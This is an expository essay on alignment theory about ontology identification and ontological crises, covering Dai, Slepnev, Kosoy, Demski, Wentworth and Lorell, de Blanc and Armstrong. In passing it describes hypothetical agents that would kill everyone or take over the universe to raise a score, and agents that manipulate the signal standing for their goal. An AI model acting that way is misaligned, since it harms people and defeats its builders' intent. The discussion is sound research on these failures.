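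In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai leans towards reading the weights as degrees of care because arbitrariness is least troubling on that reading. He adds that if every world exists, an agent can no longer say it has only a small probability of seeing a teacup turn into a pheasant, but it would still bet a large sum against it because it cares little about the worlds where that happens.

The critic hadn't completely given up on an objective measure, however. He found it hard to escape the intuition that some parts of mathematics are easier to reach than others, regardless of how human minds work. He pointed to Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" account of quantum mechanics, in which objective probabilities come from counting copies of a world. But he conceded that we might live in an infinite structure with no natural way of counting, in which case Nesov would be right.

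If every world is a program, the builder can list every program and no longer has to decide which worlds to include. But U now has to contain a weight for each program, and since only the product of weight and value affects the agent's choices, the builder can't settle the weights without also settling how values in different worlds compare. She could have read three programs and written down what each one's possible histories were worth, but to cover every program she needs a rule that assigns values to the histories of programs nobody has read.

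## Finding what is valued inside an unfamiliar program

A rule for valuing histories that nobody has read must first find the valued things in them. Take a builder who wants paperclips. If her list has one program, she can read it, learn how it records bits of metal wire, and write a test that counts the paperclips in that record. If her list has every program, the same test has to work on particles, on grids of cells and on physics that nobody has imagined. Finding what corresponds to a valued thing inside a model written in other terms is the problem of ontology identification. (An ontology, in this sense, is the kinds of things and states in terms of which an agent describes the world.)

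The test can miss real paperclips or report paperclips that aren't there, and a longer list gives it more chances to make both errors. False reports are probably the greater danger, because the agent returns whichever output raises the count most, and among all possible programs there will be some in which a small change to the record causes a false report. The builder could check for this by hand with three programs, but not with all possible programs.

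### Making diamonds

It's unclear exactly what counts as a paperclip, so people who study the problem usually choose a goal that looks exact. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power and an otherwise complicated world. A companion article, *Ontology identification*, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It also assumes that the agent has no rivals like itself and runs on a processor outside the world it acts on. If the goal is still hard to specify with these simplifications, the vagueness of human values can't be the whole explanation.

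Suppose first that the agent believes in indivisible atoms, as a chemist might have in 1900. Its model of the world is a table of atoms, each with an element, a position and a list of bonds. The builder's test looks for entries labelled "carbon" with four bonds to other entries labelled "carbon". (Even here the definition is a little loose. Neopentane, a gas, has one such atom in every molecule. But only one in five of its carbon atoms counts, against nearly all of them in a diamond, so the agent would still prefer diamonds.)

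The agent then learns that atoms have parts. Its new model lists protons, neutrons and electrons but has no entry labeled "carbon", so the test returns zero for every history in the new model, including one in which the whole Earth has become diamond.

Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes in the theory it believes, so any small remaining probability of a world with indivisible carbon atoms decides what it does. Suppose the agent gives such a world a probability of one in a million, and that a plan to make a billion tonnes of ordinary diamond scores zero there, as it does in the nuclear world. A plan to hunt for indivisible atoms that would find a thousand of them in the other world has an expected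 score of 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, so the agent chooses to hunt.

An updateless agent is worse off in this respect because the indivisible-atom programs on its list keep the weight they had before anyone discovered the nucleus.

People made the same discovery without losing track of diamonds. They concluded that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and that a bond was a sharing of electrons. A builder could write this translation into the test, but would have to decide some cases that didn't arise in the old model. For example, a very few carbon nuclei have eight neutrons instead of the usual six. This isotope, carbon-14, is unstable, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The original definition doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts in full, because it came from a model in which atoms never decay.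 A chemist would probably count the diamond for as long as it lasts.

Even a very clever agent might not sort this out for itself. *Ontology identification* considers an agent modelled on AIXI, a theoretical design with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes. This version considers only worlds made of 1900-style atoms, with a fixed rule that converts simulated photons into predicted webcam data. It runs on an impossibly powerful computer in our universe, which is nuclear and quantum-mechanical and so isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

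The agent could still predict its webcam well. Some of its hypotheses contain computers built from classical atoms, and such a computer could calculate nuclear physics and send the results to the webcam, so the evidence wouldn't rule those hypotheses out. But the diamonds they contain are made of the classical atoms in the computer's world, so the agent would try to influence that world and treat everything we call a diamond as a number in a calculation. Better prediction alone doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's predictions would already be excellent.

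### What exactly is unknown

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky set up to explain such topics, separates two difficulties. First, we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Diamonds are made of carbon, whose nucleus has six protons, and protons are made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something more basic. Second, even if we know exactly what diamonds are, we may be unable to find them in the agent's model of its surroundings.

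A builder who writes a single program for known physics mainly faces the first difficulty, since she chose the representation herself. A builder who lists every program faces both, because she doesn't know which physics is ours and most of the programs use formats that nobody designed to be read.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, goes further and argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for problems that need different methods. Some changes of model only add or remove detail, as when subatomic physics replaced atomic physics. The new detail may give a simple reduction, like the one for carbon, but one high-level thing may also have many possible low-level forms, or the two models may have no terms in common. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes,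 as when a pointing gesture that is harmless in one culture is an insult in another. Pärnpuu also discusses goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding a sister who doesn't exist.

The last case is rare in ordinary life but would be the normal one on a complete list of programs. Most programs are different universes, not finer or coarser descriptions of ours, and many contain nothing that anyone would call a diamond. The right count in those programs is zero, and the difficulty is making the test return zero instead of counting whatever most resembles a diamond.

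### Slepnev's string of bits

Dai's utility function takes execution histories as input, so someone has to specify what a paperclip looks like in each of them. In 2011, Slepnev suggested a possible way around this in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*. His agent cares about a mathematical quantity, the probability that the universal prior assigns to a chosen string of bits.

The agent's choice settles facts that this probability depends on, so the agent can control it in the same sense that Nesov's agent controlled a program without inputs. This is possible, even though the probability looks fixed, because its definition refers to all programs, including those that contain the agent, and nobody knows its exact value.

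Suppose the builder types in a string A that describes the shape of a paperclip. Every program that prints A adds to A's probability. One of these programs contains A and prints it, so it contributes the same amount whatever the agent does. Other programs run the physics of our universe, go to a particular place and time, read what is there in some format and print the result. Whether one of them prints A depends on what is there then, which the agent may be able to change.

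Suppose the physics and the reading instructions take 400 bits, and there are 2^40 places to look (about a trillion), each with a 40-bit address. A single paperclip adds 1/2^440 to the probability of A. If every place holds a paperclip, the total is 2^40/2^440, or 1/2^400, which is about a trillion times as much. Slepnev therefore expects an agent with an internet connection to make our world look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. He compares its willingness to kill everyone to AIXI's. Unlike AIXI, it probably wouldn't wreck itself by mining its own processor for silicon, because it can recognise the processor as part of the world it is calculating about.

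The sum already includes programs for every computable physics, with weights that depend on their lengths. The universal prior therefore determines which programs are included and how much weight each one gets, so the builder doesn't name a physics and has to supply only the string.

She can also specify goals that no weighted sum over worlds could express. Slepnev's example is an agent that keeps paperclips and staples in balance by making |P(A) − P(B)| as small as possible, where B is a string for a staple and P is the universal prior. If A's probability is 7 units, another paperclip widens the gap when B's is 5 and narrows it when B's is 9. The agent might fill a world with staples because paperclips are common in other programs, and someone who saw only that world would misunderstand the agent's goal.

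Slepnev called the idea scary because well-meaning people might work out which descriptions of the human brain correspond to happiness and tell an AI to make those strings more probable. He thought this might work, and might even be better than an AI with no regard for people, but that it would still lose many human values. He asked anyone who found a way to do the mathematics not to build such a thing. His warning is about the choice of string, so it applies even if the method works perfectly.

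A commenter doubted that the method would find the string. If a memory chip stores A, the complete quantum description of the chip's particles is an enormous string that looks nothing like A. Someone answered that a relatively short program would convert that description into A. The commenter doubted this too, and thought that finding and interpreting the memory might often take more data than specifying both the universe and the wanted content. He suggested an experiment in which someone runs a computer built inside Conway's Game of Life for a while, then tries to read its memory from the raw pattern of cells. The other person said he had been imagining a universe that contained only the chip, and conceded that this wasn't much use here.

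The objection doesn't remove the agent's incentive, but it does cast doubt on what the agent would build. Even if every program that reads A from our world is far longer than the one that just prints it, the short one contributes a constant, so the agent will still act to increase the rest. But suppose the shortest program that recognises A in bent wire takes 5,000 bits and one that reads A from magnetised spots takes 3,000. For the same number of copies at equally simple addresses, the spots count 2^2000 times as much, so the agent would cover the world with magnetised spots. In general, it would build whatever arrangement of matter is easiest to decode into A, and the builder has no reason to expect that to be a paperclip.

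### Kosoy's glider maximiser

Kosoy's construction starts from an agent that already has a well-defined goal in one world, which she then extends to all the others. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, the agent lives inside the Game of Life and wants gliders. It can affect only a region V, which starts small and spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction. If h is a history of the board, the agent's utility is

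U(h) = Σ β^t × n(h, t),

where the sum runs over all time steps t, n(h, t) is the number of gliders in V at step t, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The factor β^t makes later gliders count for less. Without it the sum could be infinite, since V keeps growing.

Kosoy wants to "release" this agent, so that it no longer takes for granted that it lives in the Game of Life and instead looks for the Game of Life wherever it may occur. She picks an encoding f that matches each possible history of V with exactly one of the infinite binary sequences that serve as her worlds. The histories don't have to follow the rules of the game, so every sequence decodes into some history, however chaotic. The released agent's utility for a sequence x is then

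U(x) = Σ β^t × (n_W(h, t) − α × m(h, t)), where h = f⁻¹(x).

Here f⁻¹ turns the sequence back into a history. W is the set of cells where that history obeys the rules of the game, n_W is the number of gliders in W, m is the number of cells of V outside W, and α is a positive constant. The agent's utility rises with more gliders and falls with more broken rules.

Consider a single step in which V has 100 cells, with α set to 0.1:

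| What the sequence decodes into | Cells that obey the rules | Gliders among them | Score before the β^t factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proper board with gliders | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| A proper board, empty | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A board with a faulty patch | 80 | 3 | 1 |
| Coin tosses | About 50 | 0 | About −5 |

The penalty keeps an agent from scoring well with a sequence in which someone has drawn glider shapes afresh in each frame, instead of the rules producing them. The penalty is also bounded. If V starts as one cell, it has (2t + 1)² cells at step t, and with β at one half, the discounted cell counts sum to 34. The utility therefore can't fall below −34α, so the average over all sequences exists.

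Because the average uses the universal prior, β discounts the future less than it would for a single board, which the builder may not want. With β at one half, a glider at step 100 counts for only 1/2^100 in its own history. But another program on the list runs the same history and starts its output at step 100. If the instruction to skip the first hundred steps takes 20 bits, the glider counts for 1/2^20 there. Kosoy concludes that the agent cares a good deal about the distant future even if its utility function assigns the future little importance.

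### How much depends on the encoding

The formula appears to depend heavily on f. Kosoy's examples of possible encodings include reading 1 as a live cell, reading 0 as a live cell, and reading a cell as live if the number of 1s up to and including it is odd. The sequence 1001 gives live, dead, dead, live under the first encoding; dead, live, live, dead under the second; and live, live, live, dead under the third.

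She argues that the choice matters less than it seems. Let K be the length of the shortest program that converts one encoding, f, into another, g. Replacing f with g can change a history's weight by a factor of up to roughly 2^K, just as a change of universal machine can. For the simple encodings above, K might be about a dozen bits, for a factor of about 4,000.

Kosoy adds that changing the weights may not change what the agent does. If the agent is a pattern of cells on a Life board, its action leads to the same later gliders however the history is encoded. All three encodings therefore tend to favour the same action.

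One commenter set out to design an f that would make the agent misbehave. Suppose he wants it to raise a flag whenever it sees a blue light. The agent can never determine exactly which history it is in from its observations, and in infinitely many histories, raising the flag after a blue light happens to produce gliders. He writes an f that gives those histories short codes and so more weight. This f needn't be much longer than the rule "raise the flag when the light is blue", and it would control the agent in nearly all realistic situations. If the rule takes 30 bits, the bound allows the weight to shift by a factor of about a billion.

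Kosoy agreed that the weights of histories depend on f. She replied that they depend just as much on the choice of universal machine, and that a machine that made the agent raise the flag would have to be about as complicated as an f that did so. This is a fair defence of f, since f adds no new kind of arbitrariness, but it is less reassuring about the result, because the factor applies to utilities, which evidence can't correct. The dispute about the universal prior's weights therefore also applies to the valuation.

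### Does f do all the work?

The same commenter had a more basic objection. The universe might contain gliders only in the sense that someone's laptop is running the Game of Life. If f can find those gliders, then f already contains a method for recognising high-level things in physics, and the whole problem is how to write f. If f can't, the agent has to rely on the universal prior to favour programs that describe the laptop's game as well as its particles. The commenter saw no reason to expect this, since a search for short programs will probably find the laws of physics and stop there. Even if it found higher levels of description, they might not be the ones people think in.

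Requiring the Game of Life's cells to appear in exactly the right form causes further problems. With some effort, one can read random noise as a history of the game, while a real game on a laptop may break the rules when a cosmic ray flips a bit.

Kosoy replied that the commenter was treating x as a record of an observer's experience, which is how people normally use the universal prior. In her scheme, no sequence has a fixed relation to any particular description of the universe. A program P that prints a description of our physics can be combined with a second program that picks out the cells of the game on the laptop and writes them in the code of f. The result is a longer program that is also on the list, and it prints a sequence in which the agent's formula finds the laptop's gliders. Kosoy thought the second program would be fairly short because a working computer encodes its cells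 in a natural way. The agent would then care about the laptop even though nobody had told it about laptops.

This answers the objection as the commenter stated it. The encoding f can stay simple, because the list contains every program that could connect it to physics. But the list also contains programs that connect f to physics in silly ways. One of them runs P, checks whether the agent pressed a red button, and prints a board full of gliders if it did. The construction works only if programs that find real gliders outweigh all programs like this one, and Kosoy doesn't show that they do.

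The commenter preferred to help the search by letting the programs meant to predict the world call a special procedure that simulates the Game of Life. A program that makes good use of the procedure can be shorter, so the best predictors should tend to use it wherever the world contains a game. One could then look at where they call it. But a predictor loses little by including its own simulator, especially if the real game deviates slightly from the official one. The builder could make the official procedure require less computation, or give only the procedure access to some information about the game, but the commenter admitted that both tricks have serious flaws.

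Kosoy expected a utility function for human preferences to have the same form, with the Game of Life replaced by an "innate" model of the world that people are born with or acquire as small children. This model is mostly about people, their feelings and their interactions. The released agent would care about anything with a short decoding into that model, such as biological humans and computer emulations of human brains. She noted a slight resemblance to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", according to which a mind exists wherever scattered events can be interpreted as one.

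The analogy is weakest at the penalty term. The Game of Life has an exact rule, so one can count the cells in a history that break it. Nobody has a comparable rule for people. Counting odd behavior wouldn't work as a substitute, because a person can behave oddly and a puppet can behave normally.

### Values attached to events

Slepnev and Kosoy both give the agent a function that takes complete mathematical objects as input. In 2020, Demski argued that this is the wrong place to start. He was criticizing a view he called reductive utility, which holds that worlds are basically physical, that utility is a function of whole worlds, and that this function is computable. On this view, if the world is made of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks.

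Demski's alternative draws on a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed. The agent assigns probabilities and values to events, which are things it can think about, such as "this ring has a diamond in it". Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from its experience. There need not be any complete worlds at all, since one may always be able to add another detail to an event. The values only have to fit together when the agent divides an event E according to whether some other event A also holds:

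U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Let E be "the ring has a stone in it" and A be "the stone is diamond". If a ring with a diamond has probability 0.3 and value 10, and a ring with another stone has probability 0.1 and value 2, then the value of E is (3 + 0.2)/0.4 = 8.

This approach helps when the agent learns about isotopes. It needn't rebuild its utility function from particles upwards, because "the stone is diamond" is still an event with a value of 10. The agent can now divide that event into diamonds made of carbon-12 and diamonds made of carbon-13. If one diamond in a hundred is carbon-13, the formula allows a value of 10 for both kinds, or zero for carbon-13 and about 10.1 for carbon-12. The agent keeps its goal, but the framework doesn't determine how it should value each kind.

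Demski also wanted to allow goals that no program can compute from a complete history. For example, an agent might get 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program reading the history day by day can't confirm that the button stays unpressed forever, but an agent with suitable beliefs can still compute an expected value. If it gives a probability of 1/4 to first pressing the button on day one, 1/8 to day two, 1/16 to day three and so on, that leaves 1/2 for never. The expected value starts at 0, drops to about −3.3 after one day without a press, and reaches −6 after two.

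Moving from worlds to events doesn't always make the value computable, as a counterexample from Kosoy shows. Someone picks a program at random at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on the day that corresponds to the step at which the program halts. An agent can compute the probability of a press on any given day, but the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program halts, which is uncomputable.

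She agreed with Demski that the ontology problem is real but thought that his framework offered at most a hint of a solution. It lacks an account of the language the agent uses to form events, and of how the values of those events should change as the agent learns. She would keep a utility function but define it on a "macroscopic" model of people and ordinary objects, and have the agent treat microscopic physics as a more detailed theory of how that model behaves.

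Demski doubted that people have one such model. An economist and a hippie may describe the same village in terms that hardly overlap, and someone who sees merit in both descriptions must do philosophical work before any function can combine them. He suspected this work might never end. Kosoy replied that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so an AI would have to learn how they change. She didn't expect to derive a reconciliation from the mathematics of rational choice.

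Demski's framework is also awkward for an updateless agent because it begins with a single body of beliefs and conditions it on events. One reader complained that treating the agent's own actions this way builds in evidential decision theory. The updateless agent also needs values for what happens in worlds it has never thought about, if those worlds are on its list. The framework lets it carry "diamond" into a new theory of its own surroundings, but something else has to specify which events in the new theory count as diamond events.

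### Concepts that different models share

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, have looked for conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They call a concept that meets these conditions a natural latent. "Latent" means that the model infers the concept from data because nobody observes it directly. In the simplest case, the data has two parts and the concept must meet two requirements. First, once you know the concept's value, knowing one part doesn't help you predict the other any better. Second, you can work out the concept's value from either part alone.

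Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and someone tosses it a thousand times. The coin's bias is very nearly a natural latent for the first 500 tosses and the last 500, because you can infer it with near certainty from either half, and once you know it, the first half doesn't help you predict the second. The result of the first toss isn't a natural latent, since you can't recover it from the last 500.

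Now let Alice and Bob predict the tosses equally well, using different hidden variables. Alice thinks in terms of the bias. Bob has a theory about the distribution of metal inside the coin. If Bob's variable also makes the two halves independent, it must settle Alice's, for the following reason:

1. Fix the value of Bob's variable. The two halves are now independent.
2. Alice's bias can be read from the first half, and also from the second.
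3. If the bias could still take either value, the first half would reveal it and so help to predict the second. But the halves are independent.
4. So the bias has only one possible value, and anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out Alice's.

The argument does not depend on anything specific to metal. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved a general version in which a concept that nearly meets the requirements has a nearly exact translation. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no weaker requirements guarantee a translation.

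"This stone is diamond" looks like a promising candidate. A test of hardness at one corner and a test of how light bends at another each identify the material, and once you know the material, the result of one test barely helps you predict the other. An agent that replaced a theory of indivisible atoms with one that includes nuclei could look in the new theory for whatever makes the same tests independent, and the guarantee implies that it can recover "diamond" from that. This would give Demski's agent the link it lacks between an old event and a new theory. Isotopes remain a problem, because the old theory would wrongly predict the results of a test sensitive to them, and the guarantee applies only where both models make the same predictions about the same observations.

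That condition limits the method to a small part of a complete list of programs. Two programs that produce the agent's memories and sense data may both satisfy it, but an updateless agent's choice can also depend on programs that never produce its observations. The theorem gives no translation of "diamond" between the Game of Life and our universe, because they have no tests in common. Some things people value may also not be natural latents. Whether a life is going well can't be judged from an arbitrary afternoon, whereas a stone can be identified as diamond from one corner.

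## When the description of the world changes

An agent that can find diamonds in its model of the world may lose track of them when it adopts a better model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function gives a number to each state of the old model but not to the states of the new one. Until the agent translates the function to the new model, it can't compare plans.

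De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on the temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it no longer has the inputs it needs to calculate its utility.

A crisis therefore requires a change of model over time, while ontology identification requires only two descriptions that somebody needs to match. A builder who has a program for particles and must find the people in it faces an identification problem even if she never changes her mind about physics. A change of model doesn't always cause a crisis, either. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy and then stops believing in ghosts has nothing left to do, but it is still clear what would satisfy her.

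Pärnpuu treats the two names as referring to one problem. This is understandable, because an agent that changes its model usually has to match the old model to the new one. But a design could rule out crises and still leave the matching to be done, and updateless decision theory may be one.

### De Blanc's procedure

One way to avoid crises is to define the goal on the agent's own sense data, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about their source. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a builder cares about changes in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate a signal that stands for those changes. He proposes translating the utility function instead.

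His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and the agent receives an observation. The probability of each next state depends on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each observation depends on the new state. The old model is O0 and the new one is O1, and both have the same possible actions and observations. For each action a, a table T0^a gives the probabilities of moving between the states of O0, and a table A0 gives the probability of each observation in each state. T1^a and A1 do the same for O1.

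The translation is a function φ that takes each new state to an old one. It runs in this direction because the agent can only evaluate old states. The new utility function is

U′(x) = U(φ(x)).

If φ maps a new state x to several old states, U′(x) is the average of their utilities, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same. To achieve this, he adds a map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in O1, one translates the present state into O0, applies the action there, and translates the result back.

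He measures the error of such a prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)).

It is zero if the two agree and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. If one result is certain and q gives it a probability of 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. For a whole table, de Blanc adds up the divergences for all the starting states. He then chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

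Σ D(T1^a ‖ φ⁻¹ T0^a φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + Σ D(T0^a ‖ φ T1^a φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹),

where both sums run over all the actions a. The terms with T compare how the models move, and the terms with A compare what the agent would observe. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the A terms. De Blanc's own explanation leaves it out, and the sizes of the tables don't allow it.)

### The long corridor

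In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, and every other square has a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To find φ, de Blanc's program started from random values and kept making small improvements until none was left. It stopped at different solutions on different runs. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

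| New square | Corresponding old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, the result de Blanc thought most plausible before running the program. The ends match because of the agent's observations. If φ mapped new square 5 to old square 3, the translated model would predict that the agent in square 5 sees neither end. In the new model it certainly sees the right end, so the penalty would be infinite.

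The match is much rougher in the middle. Suppose the agent steps right, and someone uses the translated old model to predict where it lands. De Blanc's maps give these results:

| Starting square | Correct result | Probability the translated model gives it | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.715 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.283 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.360 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

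The translation maps new square 2 to old square 2, and a step right from there leads to old square 3. φ⁻¹ then maps old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.283. In the translated model, a step right from new square 2 therefore most likely takes the agent to new square 4, skipping new square 3.

De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends and fairly close for the old middle squares, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but it is false for the new middle square, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

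None of this affects a goal at the end of the corridor. But suppose the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3, which was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor these are different squares. The translation gives a utility of 0.496 to the third square and 1 to the fourth, so the agent would stand on the fourth, which is second from the right. Someone who had meant "third from the left" would call this a mistake, and we can't tell from either model which description the agent's goal depended on.

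### Objections to the procedure

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions. The corridor is an easy test, since almost everyone agrees on the answer. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes most discussions for choosing examples like this and offers a scenario that its author doesn't know how he would want to resolve.

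One early reader thought changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions, and wondered whether this would make an AI behave erratically as it moved between ontologies. This second worry is less serious because de Blanc's total includes predictions in both directions, so swapping the two models, along with the two maps, leaves it unchanged.

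In 2013, a critic thought the translated utility function could be wrong even when φ was right. In his example, an agent believes it is on a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to reach the high end, so each position's utility is its number. It then learns that the line has positions 0 to 99. If φ maps each new position to an old one by dropping the last digit, positions 40 to 49 all have a utility of 4. The agent then has no reason to walk from 40 to 49, but the critic wanted utility to rise smoothly.

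A reply pointed out that φ can be uncertain, which lets utilities change gradually. This works in the corridor, where old squares with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give new squares with utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But φ comes from how the models behave, so it will be gradual only where their behaviour makes it so.

The critic's remedy was to give the agent preferences about utility functions. The agent would favour smooth or simple functions, provided that their average over the new positions corresponding to each old position equalled the old utility. (On his line, x/10 − 0.45 meets this condition exactly.) The builder would have to supply these preferences too. If she has made the agent cautious about gambling with one resource and it later discovers another, its original utility function doesn't determine how cautious it should be with the new one.

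His smaller complaint, which matters more for an updateless agent, was that the evidence for adopting a new model usually suggests a translation as well. Special relativity put a limit on velocities, but it also explained how to combine them and how acceleration changes them. He therefore thought it made more sense to treat φ as given than to construct it from the structure of the models.

A simple case supports him. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and the agent wants heads to be up. It can turn the coin over but never see it. The old and new models each have two states, and turning the coin switches between them. A translation that matches heads to heads makes perfect predictions, but so does one that matches heads to tails. Both give de Blanc's quantity a value of zero, and he can't use the labels to choose between them because his rule is that labels don't matter. If the new model comes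 with its own estimate of which side is up, one of these translations makes the agent turn the coin the wrong way.

niplav (2024) points out in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* that a new model can also make preferences inconsistent. Suppose someone would rather visit the morning star than Mars, and Mars rather than the evening star. When she learns that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, she prefers Venus to Mars and Mars to Venus. De Blanc's method would hide this conflict by averaging. If the morning star, Mars and the evening star were worth 3, 2 and 1, and φ split Venus evenly between its two old names, Venus would be worth 2, the same as Mars.

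### How a translation can fail

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considered what happens if methods like de Blanc's don't work. His example is an AI with the goal of maximising pleasure over time. After discovering relativity, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

Both reactions follow from reasonable-looking translations. Someone who travels at about 87% of the speed of light lives through five years while ten pass on Earth. If the AI measures pleasure in Earth years, five years of the traveller's happiness count as ten, so the AI has a reason to accelerate people. If it adds up the years that people live through before some date on Earth, travelling at that speed halves the traveller's total, so the AI has a reason to keep people still.

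Armstrong sorted the possible outcomes by how much of the original goal survives:

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| The goal is scrambled, and the AI can't affect how well it does | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| The goal is scrambled, and the AI can affect how well it does | People may notice the change | Very high |
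| The goal survives with a lot of noise | People will find the change hard to detect | Maximal |
| The goal survives with a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

A nearly correct goal can be more dangerous than a scrambled one because human values are complex. An AI that pursues most of them but omits something important could still do enormous harm, and its behaviour would look normal for longer than that of an AI with a scrambled goal.

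The two reassuring rows drew objections. Armstrong expected an AI that couldn't affect its own score to do nothing. Commenters answered that it would act on any remote chance that it could. One imagined an AI that cares only about moving a speck of dust by a micrometre on a distant planet, and only if that planet meets some very unlikely condition. The commenter argued that this AI would still take over the universe in case the speck was there. Armstrong replied that he meant values that are impossible to influence, not merely difficult. But an agent is rarely certain that something is impossible, so the row probably covers very few cases.

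Another commenter objected to the assumption that a confused AI is harmless. If the AI's main goal stopped working, an automatic subsystem such as the one that manages its memory might keep running and end up directing everything else, so that the AI would use its abilities to manage memory.

Armstrong later suggested that an ontological crisis may be the same problem as the failure of a trained AI in an unfamiliar environment. The AI has learned to respond to regularities that then disappear, because the environment has changed or because the AI has discovered that they weren't what it thought. On this view, the builder can't solve the problem just by preventing the AI from changing its ontology.

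### Is an updateless agent immune?

An updateless agent seems to avoid crises altogether. The argument has three premises:

1. An ontological crisis occurs only if the agent's utility function is undefined on its new model.
2. The builder gives an updateless agent a utility function that is defined, before any input arrives, on every way the listed programs could run.
3. Whatever the agent discovers, it evaluates only histories of the listed programs.

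It follows that no discovery can leave its utility function undefined.

A commenter on Armstrong's list of failures similarly argued that any AI whose prior and utility function use the same ontology never abandons that ontology. It either becomes more and more confused or explains its observations in the original terms. De Blanc expected a practical agent to have many ontologies and a probability for each. The programmer would write a utility function for one of them, and an automatic method would translate it to all the others "before the agent is turned on." For simplicity, he considered an agent with one old model and one new one.

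The argument is valid but establishes little, because an undefined goal is only one way a change of model can cause harm. A builder can satisfy the second premise by writing a function that returns zero for every history she doesn't recognise. The most dangerous outcomes on Armstrong's list all involve well-defined functions. The commenter conceded that a utility function written by people may no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended.

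A utility function that is undefined for unfamiliar input can make a failure easier to notice. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Dai describes a household robot that collects spare change. A prankster "upgrades" its model of the world from ordinary objects, such as coins, to particle physics. The robot's utility function is undefined for particles, so its software crashes, and its owner can see that something is wrong. If the function had returned zero for unfamiliar input, the robot would have kept running with no reason to prefer one action to another, and its owner might have taken longer to notice.

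Even a well-defined utility function can leave an agent without a sensible plan. Kosoy's example in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* is an agent that gets 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Since it can always press the button later without losing utility, it may put this off forever. Kosoy excludes such functions by also requiring that if a series of histories comes ever closer to some final history, the utility not suddenly drop at the final one. The button function violates this condition because pressing the button later and later brings the history ever closer to one with no press, where the utility drops from 1 to 0.

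The second premise assumes that the builder has already solved the problem, so the agent doesn't have to. To define U on all the histories, she must do for every program on her list what de Blanc's agent does for a single new model.

Writing the list in advance also means that the builder has to resolve any ontological crisis before the relevant evidence exists. As the 2013 critic observed, the evidence for a new theory tends to show how it relates to the old concepts. An agent that discovers the atomic nucleus has experiments that connect it to chemistry. A builder who wrote the list in 1900 would have had to say how much diamond there is in a nuclear world without those experiments, and to do the same for countless worlds that nobody will ever discover. Kosoy's glider function literally satisfies the premise, since it gives every binary sequence a utility, but that doesn't guarantee that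 it counts the right gliders.

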